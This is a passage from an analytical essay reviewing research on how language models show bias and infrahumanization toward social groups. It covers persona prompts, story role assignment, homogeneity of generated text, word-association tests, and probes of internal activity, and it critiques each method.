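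A second experiment avoided this problem by telling GPT-4o only to suppose that it was a man or a woman. GPT-4o then rated hostile statements about each gender, such as the claim that women are too easily offended. As a man, it rejected the statements about men more firmly than before (−1.80, compared with −1.06) and those about women less firmly (−2.08, compared with −2.58). As a woman, it rejected the statements about men less firmly (−0.54), as the theory predicts, but it also rejected those about women slightly less firmly (−2.43). On average, GPT-4o disagreed with both sets of statements under every identity.

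These studies measure agreement with opinions, and people can reject all of their opponents' values and still believe that those opponents feel remorse. Even the statement that women are easily offended describes them as too emotional.

### Comparing groups with an unmarked person

Researchers can avoid defining who "we" are by leaving out the in-group, but they still need a baseline for comparison. Hou and colleagues included "a person" in their matrix as both a perceiver and an experiencer, though they left these cells out of the gap score. The smaller Llama model generally predicted stronger emotions when the prompt didn't specify the perceiver's or experiencer's group. The other three models showed no consistent pattern.

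Readers often assume that a character whose race isn't mentioned belongs to the majority, and models may have learned to do the same, so a person described without a group label may not be neutral. Hou and colleagues suggest this assumption explains why the smaller Llama model's out-group gap was generally lower for White perceivers. Mentioning any group may also change the ratings, because it makes the story sound like it's about identity. A researcher could check this by including a label with no relevant stereotype, such as "a left-handed person". If that label lowers the ratings as much as "an Asian person" does, the model is reacting to the presence of a label.

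A model without an assigned identity may also answer from the viewpoint of a particular group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined how models judge Straattaal, a variety of Dutch associated with young people from several ethnic backgrounds. The models answered as Straattaal speakers, as outsiders and with no assigned identity. On general evaluation, their answers with no identity differed by 56 points from their answers as speakers and by 12 points from their answers as outsiders. On ethnicity, the differences were 12 points and 1 point. On gender, however, the answers with no identity were closer to the speakers' (5 points) than to the outsiders' (17 points). If a model has a default viewpoint, then, it can vary with the question.

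Chatbots complicate this further because they have learned to play the role of an assistant. In the preprint by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 usually responded to "We are" on its own by saying that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the researchers explicitly asked it to complete the sentence, its answers included "We are always ready to assist you." If that "we" refers to anyone, it refers to people who provide customer service, and the out-group would presumably be their customers.

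### Whether a persona only imitates prejudice

A persona prompt has a model play a part. When the smaller Llama model plays a Palestinian and rates an Israeli's feelings at 11 out of 100, it may be predicting how a hostile person would answer. An actor can play a racist convincingly without being one, and a model that couldn't portray prejudice would be of little use to a novelist or a historian.

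Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The smaller Llama model's gap score for nationality rose from 2.40 to 3.78 when the prompt told it to stay strictly in character. The lowest ratings corresponded to actual wars. GPT-4o's political answers changed much more when the prompt described the persona's beliefs as well as its party.

But Hou and colleagues asked the models how strongly another person had felt an emotion, without ever telling them to be prejudiced. Most people can recognize that someone from another country was terrified by a car crash. If a model playing a Canadian overlooks a Brazilian's fear, it is portraying Canadians as unsympathetic. The persona results can therefore reveal a stereotype about the perceiver, even if they provide no evidence of how the model represents the experiencer.

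The imitation may also be inaccurate. Hou and colleagues didn't have people rate the same events, so nobody knows whether real people would differ by 27 points, by one or not at all. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that nationality personas matched human answers especially badly for negative emotions such as anger. If skilled imitation caused the smaller Llama model's gap, the larger model should have been at least as good at imitating, but it showed almost no gap. The larger model may have treated the strength of the emotion as a fact about the experiencer that doesn't depend on who is judging.

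The objection is weaker against the sentence-completion studies, whose prompts don't assign a persona. But a base model still continues a text as its probable author would, and that author is usually a person with an in-group. For such a model, there may be no clear line between imitating people's habits and having its own.

Meaningless groups would make a better test. A prompt could assign the model to the Asteroids and describe other people as Asteroids or Comets, as Simon and Gutsell did with their students. The model would have no real history or stereotype from which to infer how an Asteroid feels about a Comet. Its training data might still include such experiments, and it might reproduce their usual result, so the prompt would need to avoid resembling one. The researcher could also ask the same model, without a persona, to predict how an Asteroid would rate a Comet's guilt. If the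 predictions matched the persona's ratings, imitation would be the simpler explanation.

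## Agency, inner life and variety in the text models write

People often ask language models for stories, letters and summaries, but rarely ask them how much guilt a Brazilian feels. In every story, someone has a problem, someone solves it and someone gets most of the narrator's attention. The user hasn't asked for a judgement about any group, so the model has no sensitive question to refuse. If some groups still get smaller parts or fewer thoughts of their own, a persona can't be the reason, because the model isn't playing a prejudiced person.

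### Scoring a text for agency

Here are two invented sentences about the same woman:

- Elena, a warm and gifted baker, opened her own shop.
- Elena, a warm and gifted baker, received her own shop from a generous neighbour.

Both sentences are equally polite to Elena, but in the first she makes a plan and carries it out, while in the second someone else does. One sentence of the second kind isn't evidence of bias, because people do receive help. But if a model wrote it for half of its immigrant bakers and a tenth of its other bakers, a filter for insults would miss the difference. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) gives a similar pair about becoming a doctor, in which "she daydreams" and "he pursues his dream".

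Researchers had ways of scoring such differences before chatbots became common. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) studied how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. It took four components of dehumanization from social psychology: extremely negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with non-humans, which it measured through vermin metaphors. Its definition of agency covers the ability to act, to think and hold beliefs, and to feel emotion and pain. Gray and colleagues would count feeling emotion and pain as experience, so a "denial of agency" in this framework can mean a denial of what they call agency or of what they call experience.

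The simplest score is the average pleasantness of all the words in a paragraph, based on a list of 20,000 words rated from 0 to 1, with "love" near the top and "nightmare" near the bottom. This score can mislead. For example, "A violently attacked B" scores as very negative even if the writer sympathizes with B. A second list, of 900 verbs, has separate ratings for the writer's likely attitude towards the subject and the object. For "attack", the ratings are −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim. Other researchers have built similar verb lists for power and agency, on which "opened" should score higher than "received".

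Verb lists work only on sentences with a clear subject, verb and object, so they skip much of a text. They also miss context. "Elena received the Nobel Prize" has the same verb as the sentence about the shop, although she presumably did something to earn the prize. A story may also show a character's helplessness in order to protest against it.

How dehumanizing a description is also depends on the label used for the group. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the newspaper's descriptions became more humanizing over the thirty years, but "homosexual" came to have much stronger dehumanizing associations than "gay".

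### Who needs help

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of who gets which role in models' stories, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. It collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts covered 50 situations at school, at work and in personal relationships, and none mentioned race or gender. Each situation had a neutral version and one with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

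The researchers inferred race from the characters' first names, using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. Maria, for example, counted as 72.3% Latino and John as 88.0% White. They then calculated a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the characters in the weaker role divided by its share in the stronger role. A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often as the one who needs help. The same calculation works for single names, here in the school stories from all five models:

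| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception that comes entirely from PaLM 2. Across all three areas of life, Shieh and colleagues compared Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African characters of each gender in each model. In 104 of these 120 comparisons, the ratio was above 1. The same was true in only 1 of 30 comparisons for White characters. The highest ratio was 1,308.6, for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios that large arise when the number of characters in the stronger role is close to zero, so they are better read as a sign that the group almost never has that role than as a precise multiple.

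In the neutral stories, White names made up between 71.0% and 84.1% of the characters, depending on the model and the area of life. The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) calls this kind of absence of other groups erasure and distinguishes it from stereotyping. The two can occur together, as they did for characters named Juan, who appeared only 8 times in the neutral school stories.

The wording of the prompts may have inflated the ratios. In the published examples, the word "American" describes only the person in the stronger role, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model could infer that the other student is foreign. Claude 2.0 made Maria a recent arrival from Mexico who needs John's help with Spanish, her native language, and ChatGPT 4 made Ahmed a student from Cairo. This explains the results for Jamal less well, because Jamal is a common name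 among Black Americans.

In one of Claude 2.0's stories, Jamal has lost his job and can't feed his three children. A social worker, Sara, petitions a food bank, signs the children up for free meals and arranges a payment plan with the power company, while Jamal is amazed and thanks her. The prompt asked for a social worker who helps a client, so the client would probably have been passive whatever his name. The evidence is in how the roles were assigned across the work stories, where Jamal needed help 154 times and gave it once.

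This difference in agency within the plot doesn't mean that the models portray Black men as less able to plan or feel.

### Older characters

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked at whether age has a similar effect. They generated 594 stories of about 500 words with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The stories covered 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends, and the prompts asked for a story for an older adult, a younger adult or just a person. Claude Opus 5.5 then coded who solved the main problem in each story and who helped, without being told which model had written it.

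| Model | Younger character solves it | Older character solves it | Younger character gets help from an older person | Older character gets help from a younger person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 58% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| All three | 57% | 46% | 30% | 55% |

The overall gap in solving problems was not statistically significant, and it came from Llama, the oldest of the three models. When the prompt mentioned no age, most of the main characters were around 30, and 68% solved their own problem. That share was 11 points lower for "younger adult" (57%) and another 11 points lower for "older adult" (46%), so part of the effect may come from mentioning an age group at all.

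The difference in who helps is clearer, since it goes in the same direction in every model. For older characters, the models mostly changed the helper from a friend to a grandchild, without adding much help overall. People of their own age helped older characters in only 8% of stories, compared with about 30% for younger characters. Adding the two kinds of help gives roughly 63% for older characters and 60% for younger ones.

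Sojib and colleagues also read 132 sets of stories closely and found a kind of praise that depends on low expectations. The Margaret of the title wants a new career "despite her age", as if ambition were unusual at her age. In other stories, help becomes control, as when a daughter renovates her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In a story by GPT-5, an older character feels like "a guest in her own life". That line can count against the model, because the character has lost control, or in its favour, because the story shows that she minds.

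The older characters' emotional lives seem complex. The models often wrote about their loss, their memories and their attempts to rebuild old friendships, while younger characters made new ones. Grief and nostalgia are complex emotions, so a count of secondary emotions might well be higher for the older characters, even in stories where others make their decisions. The researchers didn't count emotions, however. Another weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the prompt's request for a story "for" an older adult could mean one written for an older reader.

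### Autistic people and "robotic" communication

Older people in these stories feel a great deal but control little. The machine-like form of dehumanization that Haslam described is closer to the reverse, and autistic people often face it when others compare them to robots. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots. One described text-based communication as "overly robotic", and another thought monotone advice would make a chatbot seem less human.

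Neither was talking about autistic people, but Rizvi and colleagues made the connection. They cited earlier research in which autistic people preferred text, because it is clearer and involves less social pressure, and preferred plain robots to ones with human features. Twelve of the 16 participants hadn't considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users, a group that includes autistic people.

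The interviews show what some designers regard as human, but they don't show how any model portrays autistic people. Designers who equate humanity with expressive faces and chatty warmth may build those traits into their products, but a cheerful chatbot could still write perceptively about an autistic character. A direct test would ask a model for matched stories about autistic and non-autistic characters, then count the machine comparisons and feelings given to each character.

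### Whether models write about some groups more uniformly

All of these measures concern what happens to a character. Researchers can also compare many stories about the same group to see how much they resemble each other. Psychologists first found that people see out-groups as more uniform than their own group. Later studies suggested that status matters more than group membership, because members of low-status groups often see their own group as the more uniform one. This makes the effect easier to look for in a language model than infrahumanization, since the researcher doesn't need to give the model an in-group.

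For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for 52,000 texts, each about 30 words long, on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, with 500 for each combination of group, gender and format. BERT, a smaller language model, converted each text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording. The researchers then compared every pair of texts within each set of 500 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. In one very similar pair, one African American man "shattered stereotypes" and the other "defied stereotypes", both "in a world divided by prejudice".

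Pairs of texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than pairs about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men were. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 means a random pair about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. A difference of that size is noticeable across thousands of stories but too small to spot in two or three.

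Texts about the minority groups dealt more often with hardship, which could have made them more alike. But the difference in similarity remained both among the texts about hardship and among the rest. It also remained with six other measures of similarity.

The group labels are a weaker part of the study's design. People seldom write "White American man" unless race is the subject, whereas "African American man" may prompt a story about overcoming prejudice. Lee and colleagues argue that the unusual label should have made the White characters more uniform, so the true bias may be larger than measured. But the label could instead have made them more varied, and the true bias smaller, if "White American" is too rare a phrase to have its own stock plot. Lee and colleagues suggest using names instead.

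A follow-up casts doubt on the measurement itself. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) did without BERT, which might have its own biases about which texts are alike. GPT-4 gave one-word or very short answers about people in 18 kinds of situations, and the measure was the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

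Each p is the share of one answer. If a model gives four answers equally often for one group, the result is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one answer makes up 70% for another group and three others make up 10% each, the result is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48, so the answers for the second group are less varied.

Across five studies, the difference between groups varied greatly with the situation and with small changes to the prompt. The paper concludes that the bias is brittle, and that earlier findings may reflect the models used to measure similarity. The second conclusion is less secure because the follow-up also used a different model and much shorter answers, and a one-word answer can hardly show a bias towards stock plots.

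Caution about minorities may also make the text models write about them more alike. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, collected over 10,000 completions from one public model. They found that its replies about minority groups emphasized diversity and equity so strongly that other characteristics got little attention. If stories about a gay plumber and a gay teacher are both entirely about acceptance, they will resemble each other, and the reader will learn little about either man.

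### Alike, but not mindless

Seeing people as individuals includes assuming they have their own reasons for what they do. Two neighbours may both leave a village, one because she hates her brother and the other because she wants to study bees. A writer who has every woman from that village leave for the same reason seems to attribute the reason to the village rather than to each woman. Seeing the members of a group as all alike is therefore related to seeing less of a mind in each of them. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who came to see a group as more varied showed less prejudice and discrimination towards it.

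But a model can portray the members of a group as alike and still give them rich minds and complex emotions. If it writes 500 stories about Korean grandmothers, and each grandmother feels guilty about a sister she left behind and hopes to be forgiven, the stories are repetitive, but every grandmother has a conscience, a past and a plan. A homogeneity measure would flag these stories, but an infrahumanization measure probably wouldn't.

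Text similarity is also a poor measure of how much characters' inner lives vary, because it is affected by sentence structure and setting. Two stories that both begin at sunrise in Seoul will score as more similar than two that don't, whatever their characters are thinking. Extracting each character's goals, beliefs and emotions, and measuring the variety in those alone, would be more informative.

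### Sameness across all groups

Models also repeat themselves regardless of whom they write about. In the study by Sojib and colleagues, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur. The study doesn't report how often Gemini reused its most common name for younger adults, so the repetition may not be specific to older characters. *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning 2025 study covered by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, found that models from different companies often gave nearly indistinguishable answers to open-ended requests. Raising the setting that makes a model's word choice more random didn't help.

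When models stand in for survey participants, their answers also vary less than people's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found this in all four models it tested. When asked a question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer options.

Flat writing can still have well-developed characters. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the main characters of 4,400 stories by models with those of 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit. The models, most of them small and none of them recent, wrote more stereotypical characters but also more characters who change during the story. Most characters in both sets of stories came across as complete people whose thoughts and feelings the reader could follow, so these models give their characters an inner life by default.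 The study didn't compare human groups, and its automatic coding was less accurate than expert readers.

Because of this general sameness, only a difference between groups can count as differential humanization. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) divides the spread of a model's answers within a group by the spread among real people in that group, so a result below 1 means the model's answers are too similar. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58 when given people's profiles. The differences between groups also shrank, to about half their strength among real people. Since the model made people more alike both within and across groups, the 0.58 would be evidence of bias only if some groups scored clearly lower than others.

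## Direct questions compared with indirect tests

Many models now answer direct questions about human groups even-handedly, but their training may only have taught them to give acceptable answers. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may hide a prejudice or not notice it. One solution is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly participants sort names and words using two keys. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so researchers have had to use other indirect tests.

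### Sorting words between two names

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well on all of them. One included questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. The text didn't contain the answer, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Another test used yes-or-no decisions about individuals, and GPT-4 answered yes for 90.8% of Black people and 89.2% of White people.

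The researchers then used a word-association test. They chose two names, such as Julia and Ben, and two equally large sets of words, such as family words and career words. They shuffled the words into one list and told the model to write one of the names after each word. The score is:

(share of Julia's words that are family words) + (share of Ben's words that are career words) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means that every word went to the stereotypical name, and −1 means that every word went to the other name. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five arts subjects plus biology and chemistry, and "boy" five sciences plus philosophy and history, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

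Given the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", to "white" and all eight unpleasant words, such as "agony", to "black". Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, all now old. A harmful-content check of GPT-4's answers flagged only about 3% of the word lists for "black" and "white".

### Labels, wording and forced choices

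The scores depend heavily on how the researcher refers to the group. Bai and colleagues ran each test with three versions of the instructions, and again with synonyms in place of the original words. These are some of GPT-4's average scores:

| Groups and words | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unpleasant and pleasant words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
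| Black and White family names, unpleasant and pleasant words | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Arab and other family names, unpleasant and pleasant words | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Women's and men's names, family and career words | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The strongest result for race disappears when family names replace the colour words. "Black" and "white" had meanings such as "gloomy" and "pure" long before they were used for race, so GPT-4 may have been responding to the colours as much as to race. The family names are also a poor test. Bai and colleagues used names such as Johnson for Black people and Miller for White people, and there is little reason to expect a model to associate Johnson with Black people. Neither row settles whether GPT-4 associates Black people with unpleasant things.

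The score of −1 for Arab names didn't vary over 50 runs and appeared with only one wording, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The career result is more worrying, because it held with three sets of instructions but mostly disappeared with synonyms. The score for Hispanic family names fell from 0.89 in a pilot study to 0.00 in the main study a few months later.

To address the objection about wording, Bai and colleagues shuffled the words, used several sets of instructions, and reported an average over all these versions. Averaging makes it unlikely that one odd phrase produced the overall result, but it doesn't make the result for any particular group reliable.

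Another objection is that the word-association test forces the model to choose, while the benchmark that GPT-4 passed included "not enough info" as an answer. GPT-4 might have chosen "neither" for every word if it could, so the two results don't show that it behaves differently when the question is indirect. But even when forced to choose, a model with no association could divide the words evenly, as GPT-4 did with the Black and White family names.

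However, forced choice can turn a slight preference into a perfect score. A model writes its list one word at a time, and each answer becomes part of the text it continues. After giving "white" to three pleasant words in a row, it is likely to give "white" to the next one too. A score of 1 may therefore reflect a weak association combined with a strong tendency to continue a pattern.

Bai and colleagues reply that comparing two people reveals more about human prejudice than judging each one separately. They found the same in GPT-4, whose decisions in a related task favoured the stereotype less when it considered one person at a time. They also caution against comparing a model's score with a person's, because the human test measures speed and theirs counts answers.

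### A proposed test with primary and secondary emotions

None of the 21 stereotypes concerned complex emotions, but the method could be adapted to them, and similar tests have been run on people. *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions with the Ingroup* (Paladino, Leyens and colleagues, 2002) reports the four reaction-time experiments in which people were faster to pair their own group with secondary emotions. The samples were small, from 15 to 34 students. In the third experiment, Belgian students also sorted Belgian and North African names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the gap was 73 milliseconds in both this test and the emotion test. The secondary emotions in that experiment matched the primary ones in pleasantness but were probably kinder, because they included compassion and love, while the primary ones included desire and surprise.

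The following version for language models is a proposal that no published study appears to have run. The model receives two names, Thomas and Murat, and eight emotion words in random order. Four are secondary emotions (hope, nostalgia, guilt and contempt) and four are primary (joy, surprise, fear and anger). Each set has two fairly pleasant words and two unpleasant ones, and one of the unpleasant words is unkind. A real study would need longer lists, checked against people's ratings of kindness and pleasantness.

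The researcher scores each answer twice with Bai and colleagues' formula. The first score measures whether Thomas receives the secondary emotions and Murat the primary ones. The second measures whether Thomas receives the pleasant words and Murat the unpleasant ones:

| Words assigned to Thomas | Secondary-emotion score | Pleasantness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hope, nostalgia, guilt, contempt | 1 | 0 |
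| Hope, nostalgia, joy, surprise | 0 | 1 |
| Hope, nostalgia, guilt, joy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is the pattern infrahumanization predicts, because Thomas gets even the unpleasant secondary emotions. The second row is plain favouritism. The third row is ambiguous, and a study that reported only the secondary-emotion score would miss this.

The score can also mislead when the model divides only the primary emotions unequally. Suppose it gives Thomas and Murat two secondary emotions each but gives all four primary ones to Murat, perhaps because of a stereotype that immigrants are excitable. Both of Thomas's words are then secondary, while four of Murat's six are primary. The score is 2/2 + 4/6 − 1 = 0.67, although both names received the same number of secondary emotions. Paladino and colleagues acknowledge that reaction times have the same weakness. With a word list, the researcher can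 at least count the secondary emotions for each name separately.

Allowing "both" as an answer would better fit the theory, which predicts that judges credit the two groups equally with fear and joy. But a cautious model might answer "both" every time. The study would also need many pairs of names, for the reasons that Bai and colleagues' family names illustrate.

A test can also leave out emotions. In *Beyond secondary emotions*, Viki, Winchester and colleagues used human-related and animal-related words, and found that people more readily paired their own group with the human-related ones. A chatbot would probably identify this as a test of prejudice, since linking immigrants with animals is a well-known insult. A question about nostalgia is much less likely to trigger a guarded answer.

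### Seven tasks with the same groups

Bai and colleagues' test is only one way to hide a question. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, compared seven tasks, using the same groups in each. The researchers, who work at the company Enkrypt AI, covered gender, caste, race, religion, social class, health, accent, country and political affiliation. They tested seven models from 2025 and 2026. The table shows how often four of them gave the stereotypical answer when they answered at all:

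| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-4.1 (reasoning) | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two people for a role or favour | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judging which of two sentences is more plausible | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Writing a short comparison | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Completing a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Filling in a blank | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
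| Choosing how a story continues | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Assigning two people to two jobs | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Kumar and colleagues class the first two tasks as direct and the last four as indirect. They conclude that models resist stereotypes when the question is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. Their scores don't follow this pattern. Almost every answer to the first task was stereotypical, though it is the most direct. For example, it might ask which of two people from different castes should eat with the village elders. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.85 on the direct tasks and 0.47 on the indirect ones, the reverse of what the conclusion implies. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the pattern only slightly, averaging 0.53 on the direct tasks and 0.62 on the indirect ones.

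Part of their explanation is that the models refuse some direct questions, and refusals don't count in these scores. On average, the models refused 16% of the prompts in the first task, compared with 10% in sentence completion. That difference is much smaller than the differences between tasks in the table.

The answer options seem to affect the results more than whether the question is direct or indirect. The first task tells the model to reply with one word, which leaves no room for "either". The story task has three options, one of them neutral, and even Grok-4.1 and Kimi-K2 chose the stereotypical option less than 40% of the time. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as unbiased throughout, but a model choosing at random among three options would score 0.33, and one that always chose the neutral option would score 0.

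They reply to the forced-choice objection that the same stereotypes appear in tasks without a choice between two people, such as filling in blanks and completing sentences. This only partly answers the objection, because the model must still fill the blank with one of the listed groups, and the sentence task may require a negative sentence about a named group and a topic such as untouchability. A sentence about the cruelty of the caste system could meet that requirement and still be counted as a stereotype.

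The fill-in-the-blank prompts also test knowledge. One describes someone who "was considered pure and sacred" and lists four groups, including Brahmins, the priestly caste. "Brahmin" is the right answer to a question about how Indian society has ranked people, even for someone who rejects the ranking. Similarly, some political associations, such as linking a party with its ideology, are accurate. Political affiliation had the highest average score of any type of group (0.84), and religion had the lowest (0.58).

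The job task's label as an implicit test is hard to defend because the prompt explicitly tells the model to decide "based on common societal perceptions". The models differed most on this task. Kimi-K2 gave the lower-status job to the person from the disadvantaged group 98% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini did so only 7% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini wasn't even-handed either, since it reversed the stereotype in 93% of cases despite being told to follow society's view.

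When filling in blanks about race, the models refused 13.6% of prompts with negative descriptions but only 3.4% of those with positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. If models also refused to link guilt, shame or contempt with minority names, a test of secondary emotions would lose many of the unpleasant ones, which help to separate infrahumanization from favouritism.

### Giving people the model's test

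*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* compares direct and indirect measures of whether people and models associate Straattaal words, such as "doekoe" for money, with people from migrant families.

In the human part of the study, 83 people took a reaction-time test and also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on a scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background". As a group, they strongly associated Straattaal with a migration background in both tasks, and their ratings of the two differed by 45 points out of 100. But the strength of a person's association in one task didn't reliably predict its strength in the other (a correlation of 0.19).

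Seven models did the same rating task. For the indirect measure, they took a version of Bai and colleagues' test, assigning 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to names such as Mohamed and Thomas:

| Model | Word-association score | Difference in direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44 |
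| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

Only Gemma 3 12B looked neutral when asked directly but gave stereotyped answers when tested indirectly. Most of the other models already showed the association when asked directly. The two measures correlated at 0.58, and at about 0.7 when the word-association prompt named the language varieties and groups. This is higher than the human correlation, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the human one is calculated across individuals and the other across models playing different roles. Models that know more Straattaal may also score higher on both tasks for that reason alone.

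The association is also partly correct, since Straattaal developed among young people from several migrant communities. A model could score 0.87 because it has learned some Dutch sociolinguistics. Developers have little reason to train models to avoid stating such a fact, so the study can't show how the two measures would compare on a more sensitive question, such as which group feels less remorse.

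The study's most useful contribution is a check on the word-association test itself, which the researchers gave to 40 people. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 completed lists, every Straattaal word went to the migrant name and every standard Dutch word to the other. The participants had probably noticed the two kinds of words and names and applied a rule. The researchers conclude that the test indirectly measures attitudes people would report openly, not automatic ones.

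If people can tell this easily what the test measures, there is no reason to assume that a large language model can't. The researchers add that a model uses the same learned parameters in both tasks, so its answers may differ just because the prompts draw on the same associations to different degrees. The difference needn't mean that the model has both an open attitude and a hidden one.

### Reading impressions from a model's internal activity

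Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, without using its answers. Deas and McKeown (2025) did this in *Artificial Impressions* with three small open models to find out whether they represent a user as warm or competent.

The researchers first had each model write about 275,000 messages that users with certain traits might send to a chatbot, such as a "friendly and meticulous" user or a "caring, unintelligent" one. They then fed the messages back into the same model and recorded its internal activity at each layer as numbers. They trained a linear probe, a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict whether a message came from a warm or a cold user. They trained a second probe to predict whether the user was competent, and tested both probes on messages not used in training.

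The probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. When the models were asked for their impression of "me" after reading a message, they did barely better than chance (48% to 57% correct) because they nearly always called the user warm and competent. They did better when the question about the same text referred to "the author" instead, reaching 81% for warmth in the best case, so asking about a third person revealed some of what politeness toward the user had hidden.

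Deas and McKeown also applied the probes to texts in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans. In pairs of texts with matching content, the probes scored the African American Language versions as clearly less competent and slightly less warm than the versions in mainstream White English. Unlike the word-association test with "black" and "white", this comparison doesn't depend on a racial label, and the model can't refuse.

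A successful probe shows that a simple program can extract the information from the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a library's records might reveal which readers are rich, because they borrow books about yachts, even if the librarians treat everyone the same. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would need to alter the activity that the probe reads and check whether the model's replies change.

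Deas and McKeown offer weaker evidence of a connection. In real conversations, messages that the probes rated as warmer and more competent received replies that a larger model graded as better. Messages rated as less competent received more hedged replies. But vague or badly written messages are harder to answer well, and the analysis controlled only for the length of the message and the reply.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. The model's "incompetent" messages contained misspellings and slang, and informal words such as "gonna" also occur in African American Language. The probe may have learned to recognize informal writing and rated the dialect as less competent for that reason. This would still matter if the model's behaviour depended on the same signal, since mistaking a dialect for carelessness is a common prejudice. But the probe would then be measuring a judgment about a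 way of writing, which doesn't imply that the model represents the writer as feeling less guilt or planning less. Deas and McKeown call impressions "a useful analogy" and don't suggest that the models actively form them.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

High scores on an association test could mean only that the model has learned what many people believe. The same is true of low ratings it gives when asked about society's views.

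Bai and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a model without such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes, and they recommend their test as a way to find areas worth investigating. As evidence that the associations matter, they report that GPT-4's scores predicted its choices in the related decision task. They also say that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious or unconscious, in a model or in a person.

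Different indirect measures should also agree if they detect the same thing. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word-association scores with associations in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. GPT-4's own embeddings weren't available, so they used embeddings from separate OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. With Llama 3 8B, whose internal activity they could examine, the two measures again agreed for whole stereotypes but not for individual prompts. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence, even when the broader pattern is fairly stable.

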